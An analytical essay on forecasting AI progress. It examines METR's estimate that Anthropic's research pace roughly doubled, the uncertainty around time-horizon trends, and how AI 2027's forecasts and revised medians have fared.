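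Coding is only part of AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) worked out what this might mean for research. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with anything else. A standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, called Cobb-Douglas, then gives:

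`researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8`

The result hardly changes if code and other work are somewhat harder or easier to substitute for each other. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If the two are hard to substitute, the eightfold increase implies that AI has made coding extremely fast, which leaves researchers much more time for other work. If they are easy to substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so AI has sped up each hour of coding less. A strict bottleneck, where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, would not fit the data, because code output could then have at most doubled.

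Kwa is less sure that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate of researcher uplift to roughly 2. Staff may also be writing code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

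Research requires both people and compute for experiments. Kwa uses Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. Under this estimate, a 2.8-fold uplift in researchers' speed makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires a 3.5-fold uplift.

Faster research doesn't speed up overall AI progress by the same factor either, because much of that progress comes from larger training runs. In Crox's comparison, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold. At those rates, improving algorithms 1.8 times as fast would make effective compute grow only about 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code would thus increase the pace of progress by about 40%, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

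### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the overall pace directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, hiring and AI use. In November, METR reported from this work that the pace had doubled for well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors.

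At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the published scores alone don't establish a doubling. METR also relied on internal measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted these, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

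Newer, unreleased models also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers told METR of early signs that this might change.

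Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Training compute is not growing any faster, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for the doubling. If researchers and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

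Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra thinks matches surprisingly well. The match is modest support, because people have judged their own speed-up badly before. The reported uplift is also far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from July, though Kwa counted only help with coding and AI improved in the months between. An uplift of ten would mean AI saves 90% of researchers' time. Since AI can't yet do the most important parts of training alone, people would have to direct that work in a tenth of the time it used to take.

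Part of the public argument was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report for August had put the speed-up below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

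### Will the faster pace last?

METR measured the pace over roughly one year. A forecaster also has to assume what the pace will be after that, and how much that assumption matters depends on how far away the threshold is.

| Pace from now on, relative to March 2024 – October 2025 | Wait for a threshold 2 years away at the old pace | Wait for a threshold 10 years away at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
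| Returns to the old pace | 24 months | 120 months |
| Stays 1.3 times as fast | 18 months | 92 months |
| Stays twice as fast | 12 months | 60 months |
| Stays 3 times as fast | 8 months | 40 months |
| Starts twice as fast and doubles every year | 9 months | 26 months |

If the acceleration compounds, the wait for the nearer threshold falls only from 12 months to 9, but the wait for the distant one falls from five years to just over two.

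Cotra considers compounding a reasonable default, because better AI should speed up researchers even more, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how thorough the search was, and the public version includes no forecasts for future models.

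The argument against compounding starts from the same diminishing returns that Cotra used to estimate the uplift. Before AI helped much, companies offset diminishing returns by hiring more researchers and buying more compute. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving their speed, progress would jump and then gradually slow. Even a pace of twice the old rate would last only if AI kept making researchers faster, or if companies expanded compute or hiring faster than before.

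METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear measures of success, and it is unclear how well it applies to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which will make a further speed-up harder to detect. The assessment is better evidence about the present. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster using those figures would probably have started the feedback calculation with too small a speed-up and reached too late a date. AI 2027's coding error made the speed-up grow too quickly after the start, which led to too early a date.

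## What the reported intervals cover and what they leave out

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up has a range, as does nearly every other number in a timeline forecast. These ranges look alike on a chart, but forecasters compute them differently, and each range reflects only the factors its forecaster allowed to vary.

| Kind of range | Example | What varies | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
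| Bootstrap interval for one system | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon: 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | The mix of tasks and attempts | Human times, the curve, the kinds of task |
| Interval for a growth rate | Doubling time of 166 to 240 days | The mix of tasks and attempts | Exponential growth, the years covered, the list of systems |
| Prediction interval | The best system's horizon three years from now | Future luck, and error in the estimated trend | The type of model |
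| Spread of simulations | AI 2027's dates for a superhuman coder | Inputs drawn from chosen distributions | The equations, and any input with a single value |
| Overall judgement | Lifland's range for the Automated Coder: June 2027 to October 2070 | Whatever the forecaster thinks of | Nothing explicit |

METR's ranges are confidence intervals. If the assumptions hold, the method behind a 95% confidence interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Moss's ranges are credible intervals, which contain 95% of the probability under one model and its prior assumptions. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses "confidence interval" only for quantities that are fixed but unknown, such as a past growth rate. A prediction interval is for a future value, so it also has to account for future random variation.

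### Redrawing the tasks

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and computed the interval around it by bootstrapping, which creates many hypothetical test suites by resampling the real one. For each suite, METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task the same way, then fits its usual curve. According to Kwa's note for METR, only 2.5% of these resampled suites give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes.

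METR's interval measures how much its time-horizon estimate depends on which tasks it happened to include. The dependence is large, since the top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. A forecast that starts from the top gives a date 14 months earlier than one that starts from the bottom if the horizon doubles every four months, and 24 months earlier if it doubles every seven. The interval also extends further above the estimate (a factor of 4.2) than below it (a factor of 2.7), probably because a strong system fails too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit on its horizon.

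Redrawing tasks from the suite can't produce a kind of task that the suite lacks, such as a 100-hour project or a conversation with a client. The human times also stay the same in every redraw, so a two-hour task that METR lists at six hours always counts as a six-hour task. In his analysis for METR, Barry could not rule out that correcting timing errors would cut the strongest systems' horizons by 60%, though he thought it was also possible that no cut was needed. A 60% cut would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 4.8 hours, which is below METR's entire interval. Every redraw also uses METR's curve, and Barry's alternative curves lower recent estimates by up to 35%.

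Independent errors partly cancel, so multiplying them together overstates the combined error. If the choice of tasks and the human times could each put the horizon off by a factor of two, together they would typically put it off by a factor of about 2.7, rather than four.

### The interval for the doubling time

If METR happens to choose easy tasks, it will overestimate every system's horizon, and the trend line will move up without changing its slope. This is another reason Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Their bootstrap gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

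Every redraw, though, uses an exponential growth curve, data starting in 2019 and the same list of systems. The interval leaves out the possibility that the growth rate has changed. On METR's original suite, the doubling time for systems released since 2024 was 109 days, far outside the interval.

METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 was a partial test of such intervals. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which METR (2026) reports is inside the old interval. But METR adds that the interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new suites overlap substantially. Replacing part of the suite shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, so replacing all of it could have a larger effect.

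An interval for the slope also doesn't show how far a single system can be from the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). This matters for a forecast of when the first AI will cross a threshold, because a single system far above the trend can cross it early.

### From errors to dates

The wait for a threshold is the number of remaining doublings, n, multiplied by the doubling time, D. For small errors, the error in the date is roughly:

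`error in date = D × (error in n) + n × (error in D)`

A factor-of-two error in today's horizon therefore always shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, while an error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. The formula leaves out errors in the shape of the curve because it assumes that the doubling time, D, is constant. The table starts from a horizon of five hours and a doubling time of five months.

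| Source of error | Threshold of 20 hours (2 doublings) | Threshold of 167 hours (5.1 doublings) | Threshold of 10 working years (12 doublings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error | 10 months | 25 months | 60 months |
| Today's horizon wrong by a factor of two | 5 months either way | 5 months either way | 5 months either way |
| Doubling time wrong by 20% | 2 months either way | 5 months either way | 12 months either way |
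| Each doubling really 10% shorter or longer than the last | Half a month either way | 5 months earlier or 6 later | 24 months earlier or 47 later |

For the 20-hour threshold, today's horizon is the main uncertainty. At about five doublings, the three errors are nearly equal. For the ten-year threshold, the shape of the curve matters so much that, if the errors are independent, measuring today's horizon perfectly would reduce the combined error of about three years by less than half a month.

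Errors in the starting point and the growth rate aren't fully independent. Suppose METR overestimates the newest system's horizon by a factor of two, and a forecaster draws a trend line through that system and one released two years earlier. The starting point is then one doubling too high, and the trend adds one doubling too many every two years. Two years ahead, the forecast horizon is four times too long. Both errors make the forecast date too early.

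### How errors grow in other technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly errors grow in forecasts of technology costs. They modeled progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock. A forecaster who fits an ordinary trend line assumes that a technology that gets ahead of the line will fall back to it. In a random walk, the technology keeps its lead, and the next year's progress starts from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

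A forecast made τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks keep arriving, and if each has a variance of K², together they contribute K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ by averaging m past yearly changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and the error in it repeats for τ years, which contributes K²τ²/m. The sum is:

`variance of forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)`

The forecaster must also estimate K from the same short record. The average squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) when measured against the estimated K² instead of the true K². The next table omits this factor and gives the typical error size as a multiple of K.

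| Years ahead | Trend known exactly | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 6 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, error in the estimated trend adds as much variance as all the future shocks combined. METR's original series covered about six years, so a forecast for the early 2030s is close to that point. If progress is a random walk, testing more AI systems from the same six years would do little to reduce the trend error, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last values.

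Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, up to 20 years ahead. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, most of them overlapping, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implies, because good and bad years for cost reduction tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for these runs, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual one.

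Suppose a forecaster estimates from six years of data that the time horizon typically deviates from its trend by half a doubling a year. Three years ahead, the typical error from the table would be about 1.1 doublings. Allowing for uncertainty in K raises it to 1.4, and allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 1.9. At seven months per doubling, an error of 1.9 doublings is more than a year.

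Half a doubling may be too low for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On their scale, transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, and DNA sequencing costs fell by 0.84 with a K of 0.83. METR's time horizon grew by about 1.2 a year on the same scale, faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied. If it followed the same pattern, its K would be nearly 1.4 doublings, but a relationship fitted to costs may not hold for task lengths.

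Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because they had not clearly improved over their full records. This favored extrapolation, since a forecaster at an earlier date could not have known which ones to drop. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that technological change is too irregular to forecast at all. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

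Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data. They report results for windows of up to 16 yearly changes. Windows of up to 35 gave similar results, though only a few technologies had enough data for them. By their formula for forecast errors, a forecaster looking four years ahead makes errors about a third larger with two years of data than with six. Using only the systems released since 2024 therefore makes sense if the pace changed that year. If it did not, discarding the earlier data is likely to make the forecast less accurate.

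### Why intervals prove too narrow

A 95% prediction interval should miss the outcome one time in 20. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested this on 1,001 data series from a forecasting contest. For the great majority of series and methods, the intervals contained about the right share of the data used to fit the models, but far too few of the later values.

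The 2014 Hyndsight blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that, for a common family of forecasting methods based on weighted averages of past data, intervals meant to contain 95% of later values contained only 71% to 87% of them. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would have to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 95%.

Chatfield gives several reasons why forecast intervals are often too narrow, and most apply to AI timelines. The forecaster may have the wrong model, or the right one may change. A model that depends on outside inputs, such as spending on compute, needs forecasts of those too. Extreme errors may be more common than a bell curve allows. Estimating the parameters also adds error, which Chatfield thinks can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, and Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend to 12 leading systems.

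Uncertainty about the model can be the largest part of a forecast's total uncertainty. Chatfield describes an audit in which the statistician David Draper examined ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, the only part analysts normally report. An interval based on that 20% alone is less than half as wide as one based on the total variance.

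A similar calculation is possible for the time horizon. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, three of Moss's four curves reach a horizon of 125 years, and the fourth almost never does. If a forecaster leaves out the fourth and gives the other three equal weight, about 40% of the variance in the date of reaching that horizon comes from within the curves and 60% from the choice between them.

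Bootstrapping does not correct for a wrong model. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which bootstrap intervals were far too narrow. A better approach is to average over several models, as AI 2027 partly did by splitting most of its probability between exponential and superexponential growth. But the forecaster has to choose the models and their weights, and past data can't determine the weights when the curves fit equally well.

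Forecast intervals aren't always too narrow. According to the University of Nicosia, the two most accurate entries in a later contest, the M4, were the first known methods to get their 95% intervals right. But contestants could check their methods against many series, whereas someone forecasting AI has one short history and is predicting when systems will cross a threshold that none has reached.

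### Inputs that a simulation holds fixed

Running a simulation more times smooths the chart of dates but adds no evidence about the inputs. AI 2027's forecasters drew most inputs from distributions they had chosen, but titotal pointed out that they used fixed values for the starting horizon and, at first, for α, the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks.

Fixing α had by far the larger effect, because the date when the superexponential curve reaches infinity depends only on α and the first doubling time. The next table uses the forecasters' 80% range for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, and shows how the ranges change if the missing uncertainty is a factor of two either way. The factor of two is an illustrative assumption.

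| Forecast | 80% range with the input fixed | 80% range with the input uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential curve, time to a 1.5-month horizon, starting horizon uncertain | 25 to 90 months | 25 to 90 months |
| Superexponential curve, time to an infinite horizon, α uncertain | 25 to 90 months | 18 to 122 months |

In the first row, uncertainty about the starting horizon changes each end by less than a month. About ten doublings remain, so an error of one doubling in the starting horizon matters much less than the wide range for the doubling time. titotal was right that the forecast should include uncertainty in both inputs, but only omitting the uncertainty in α made the range much too narrow. Including it extends the range by more than two and a half years at the late end and only about seven months at the early end.

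Even the median depends on the shapes of the distributions. As titotal notes, when waits have long right tails, as in AI 2027, the median of their sum is longer than the sum of their medians. The "benchmarks and gaps" method adds several waits, so a reader who adds up the forecasters' median estimates will get too early a date for the model's median. Hobbhahn's complaint that Biological Anchors was too certain was also about fixed inputs.

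### When three methods agree

A forecaster can try to reduce uncertainty by using several methods, as Kokotajlo did with time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Agreement among the methods justifies less confidence if their errors are correlated.

Suppose the date from each of the three methods has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 11 months, so the extra methods barely improve the estimate. Correlated errors also make close agreement more likely. Two methods with independent errors would typically differ by 17 months, and two with a correlation of 0.8 by less than 8.

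The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and in the full AI Futures Model the methods also share a simulation. Each method estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need, and the simulation turns that amount into a date by modeling compute growth, algorithmic progress and AI's help with research. If the simulation overestimates the growth of compute, all three dates will be too early but may still agree.

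Forecasts for older technologies show that different methods can fail together. Moore's law, as forecasters generalise it, predicts that costs fall at a steady rate over time, while Wright's law predicts that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both and finds that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. This is unsurprising, since the two laws make nearly the same prediction when production grows steadily. AI companies' revenue, coding uplift and time horizons all rise as AI improves, so a slowdown in AI progress would probably make the forecasts extrapolated from all three too early.

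Agreement between the methods still has some value. If the uplift method had given 2040 while time horizons gave 2028, the forecasters would have learned that at least one set of inputs was badly wrong. The methods also have some separate weaknesses, since revenue doesn't depend on METR's tasks and time horizons don't depend on profit margins. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is therefore reasonable, but a range that treated the three methods as independent would be too narrow.

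### Adjustments by hand

The three AI Futures forecasters adjusted their model's output before publishing their forecasts. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also shifted to later dates, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, while Kokotajlo shifted one month earlier.

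Halstead moved ten percentage points of probability from the years before 2030 to the years after 2035, leaving the chance for the years between at about 20%. Halstead gave one reason to expect earlier dates, that spending on AI looked higher than the model assumed, and two reasons to expect later ones: undiscovered problems and the difficulty of making AI trustworthy enough to do the work alone.

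One way to interpret the new figures is as a weighted average of the model's forecast and a second forecast to use if the model is wrong. A forecaster would get the same figures by giving the model 75% weight, with a second forecast of a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035, or by giving it 50% weight, with a second forecast of 50% and 70%. A reader who sees only the final figures can't tell how much Halstead trusts the model.

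Halstead published rules for simulating the time from the Automated Coder until AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Halstead applied a maximum that varied between runs and, to allow for unforeseen delays, a six-month minimum with a probability of 25%. Someone who disagrees can change either number and rerun the calculation. By contrast, AI 2027's "all things considered" forecast adjusted for geopolitics and the economy, and titotal found no further explanation of how.

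Forecasters have good reason to make such adjustments. A simulation's output doesn't account for the chance of a bug in its own code, and the bug in AI 2027's simulation moved the forecasters' median by nine months. A forecaster who suspects that a model has unknown faults but reports its output unchanged gives a narrower range than they believe. Chatfield thinks that no method of computing intervals is likely to succeed when the underlying structure suddenly changes, but people can at least consider such changes.

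Farmer and Lafond also recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, even though experts copy one another and may have interests at stake. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by roughly a factor of three. Chatfield says that ranges based on judgement are usually too narrow as well. Someone who widens a model's range by hand may therefore not widen it enough.

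Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to know which way to adjust. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 had been the right choice for a superhuman coder, rather than the AI 2027 model's median of December 2028. Three months later, Lifland moved the forecasts earlier because METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the August model. The surprise was on the early side, where neither Halstead nor Lifland had added any probability, though one surprise doesn't prove that the range was too narrow.

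## How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecast dates for advanced AI are still in the future, so nobody can yet check the ranges around them directly. Moravec's date of about 2010 for human-level AI is a rare exception. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can tell whether events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

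Before a forecast's target date, researchers can check its predictions about intermediate steps, run the forecasting method on old data (a backtest), or look at how forecasters have revised their forecasts. These checks provide weaker evidence than the final outcome would. Intermediate results mostly show whether the trend has continued, not whether the assumed threshold for AI's arrival is correct. Whoever runs a backtest already knows the outcome. A revision shows only that a forecaster no longer believes the earlier date.

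### A one-year test of the time-horizon trend

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up recently. According to Cotra, their figure for the period since 2024 was 118 days, or about four months. Forecasters at the time could have used either rate, so it is fair to test both.

The leading system at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106 minutes) on the suite METR introduced in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released just under a year later, reached about 12 hours on the same suite (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The table rounds the gap between the releases up to a full year, which slightly favours the slower trend.

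| Doubling time | Projected horizon, February 2026 | Range implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval | Measured horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 1.8 to 5.8 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 4.3 to 14 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The trend with a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 3.7 and would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, 13 months late. The trend with a four-month doubling time was too low by a factor of 1.5 and would have reached 12 hours about two months late. Growth from one hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

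Both measurements are rough. If their errors are independent, combining the two intervals on a logarithmic scale gives growth of between 4 and 74 times, or a doubling time of 1.9 to 5.6 months. That range includes four months but not seven. It is probably a little too wide. METR (2026) points out that systems tested on the same tasks tend to share errors, so comparisons between them are more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

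The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because METR calculated the 60-minute figure before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026 and the 12-hour figure afterwards. METR's uncorrected estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was about 14.5 hours, so using uncorrected figures for both would show even faster growth.

The choice of tasks matters more. The doubling time becomes 4.2 months if Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays near an hour and Opus 4.6 gets 7 hours 11 minutes, the private-tasks figure in Barry's research note for METR (2026). Adding Barry's correction for errors in the human times lengthens it to about five months. At that rate, the four-month forecast looks slightly too fast, but the seven-month forecast is still clearly too slow.

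The result holds for Claude Opus 4.5 as well as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Extrapolating the slower trend to that date gives 2.4 hours, and extrapolating the faster one gives 4.8.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding tools affect the software market, includes a similar backtest with more systems. It fits a trend to leading models released before February 2025 and compares it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long.

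If each model were equally likely to land above or below the line, independently of the others, all eight would land above it once in 256 tries. But the models are not independent. They faced the same tasks, and many grew out of the same methods or out of one another. A standard formula converts n results with a shared correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

`effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

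If the eight models' results had a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, they would count as 1.2 independent results. The backtest is good evidence that the old trend was too slow for this period, but it provides little more than one observation of whether old trends are generally too slow.

Some forecasters used the faster rate in advance. In April 2025, a forum commenter started from a horizon of about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that pace, AI would reach 16 hours, the limit of METR's tasks, in about 12 months. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours. The forecast was close, but so many people were posting forecasts that at least one was likely to be close by chance.

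Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how much the choice of growth rate still mattered. Extrapolating a seven-month doubling time gave a time horizon of about 16 hours for the end of 2026. The rate since 2024 gave 43 hours and the rate for 2025 alone gave 54, both above Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra later concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven years. That was true this time, but a single year is a noisy sample, and Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts for other technologies.

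It may never be possible to check the forecast properly. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR stopped adding to the original chart after Mythos Preview in May. The estimate for Mythos Preview was already above the range METR considers reliable. METR's November measurements use longer tasks, so comparing them with a forecast made for the old suite would mix the effects of faster progress and a different test. By March, Cotra expected time horizons on the old kind of task to pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could show it.

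### AI 2027 graded by its own forecasters

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many predictions specific enough to check, and the AI Futures Project has graded them twice. For each quantity, the forecasters estimate the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

The first grading, in early 2026, covered the predictions for 2025 and gave an overall pace of about 65%. The forecasters averaged within categories such as compute and benchmarks, then combined the categories. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than direct measures of ability. That choice is reasonable, but it lowered the grade by up to 19 percentage points.

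In August 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Progress may have been catching up with the scenario, but the two grades cover different predictions. The forecasters had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, split their estimate of AI's effect on research into separate figures for public and internal systems, and left one prediction about Chinese compute ungraded for lack of data. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the rise from 65% may partly reflect the change in predictions rather than acceleration.

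The forecasters say their biggest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey question they had chosen showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. They may well have, but forecasters who question a measure only when a prediction fails will tend to grade themselves too generously.

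AI was also speeding up research much less than the scenario had predicted. The gap is partly due to the forecasters later lowering their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began.

The forecasters' record on politics and competition was mixed. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened. The leading American company had a lead of three to nine months in the scenario, but the forecasters estimated that the real lead at the end of 2025 was zero to two months. They also doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security the scenario described. They correctly predicted that coding would be central in early 2026, and their predicted six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was close to their later estimate of at least four months. Some of the successes were easy,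 such as the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification, which described what companies were already doing when the scenario came out.

The same people wrote the predictions, chose the measures, judged the unclear cases and combined the scores. They published a spreadsheet of the 2025 predictions and outcomes, so others can redo that part of the grading with different choices.

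The scenario was faster than the forecasters themselves expected, so a pace below 100% does not necessarily mean they were too optimistic about speed. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that publishes career advice and research on AI risk, they thought a superhuman coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in the story. The scenario puts that event in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Adding 18 months gives 41 months, or an average pace of 56% of the scenario's. A pace of 70–90% is therefore slower than the scenario but faster than the forecasters expected.

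Turning the pace into a date requires further assumptions. If the pace stayed at the first grade of 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would begin in late 2027. When the forecasters allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, the date became mid-2028. In August they calculated that a pace of 75% would produce the Automated Coder in mid-2027, while Kokotajlo put the date at early 2028 for a pace of 60%. All these dates depend on the rest of the scenario being right, including AI greatly accelerating its own development, most of which comes after the period graded so far.

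### Nineteen months of revised medians

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The later medians in the table are for the Automated Coder, a similar but slightly easier milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model of how AI speeds up research |
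| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; rapid adoption of coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |

In 2025, forecasts moved to later dates, partly to account for improvements getting harder to find as a field advances. According to 80,000 Hours, the original model had left this effect out, and including it added one to two years.

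The spring revision relied more on events. The AI Futures Project cited three newly measured systems that had kept to the fast trend, and the faster growth on METR's revised suite. It also cited Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The group gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept predicting that research would soon be automated, because it would have been evidence for later dates if they had stopped.

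In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic moved the forecasts earlier again, to 2027 even for the harder Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Lifland's 2030 forecast was for an easier milestone, so his timeline shortened by more than three years.

Forecasters who revise their dates in response to new evidence are doing better than those who never do, so such revisions don't prove that the forecasts are worthless, though critics sometimes treat them as proof. A better test is whether anyone can predict the direction of the next revision. With good forecasts nobody should be able to, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next month already has a reason to name it today.

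Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians earlier three times in a row in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would match a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that they reacted too cautiously to the first signs of faster progress.

There is also a limit to how much a probability should move in total. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a chance of p, updates as evidence arrives, and ends at 0 or 1 when the outcome is known. If the updates use the evidence correctly, then on average:

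`sum of squared revisions = p × (1 − p)`

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the sum of the squared changes should average 0.25 by the time the answer is known. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 30% and back, twice, accumulates 0.16 and ends up no closer to an answer. One forecaster can exceed the average through bad luck, but a group that regularly exceeds it is reacting to noise.

A forecast can also change because of corrections to its model rather than new evidence about AI. When AI 2027's forecasters fixed their code and other errors, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30% with Lifland's settings. If a 55% forecast is well calibrated, the squares of its changes should add up to about 0.25 on average by the time the outcome is known. The square of this change is 0.06, about a quarter of that total. The correction improved the forecast, but it also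 showed that the earlier probability was less reliable than it looked.

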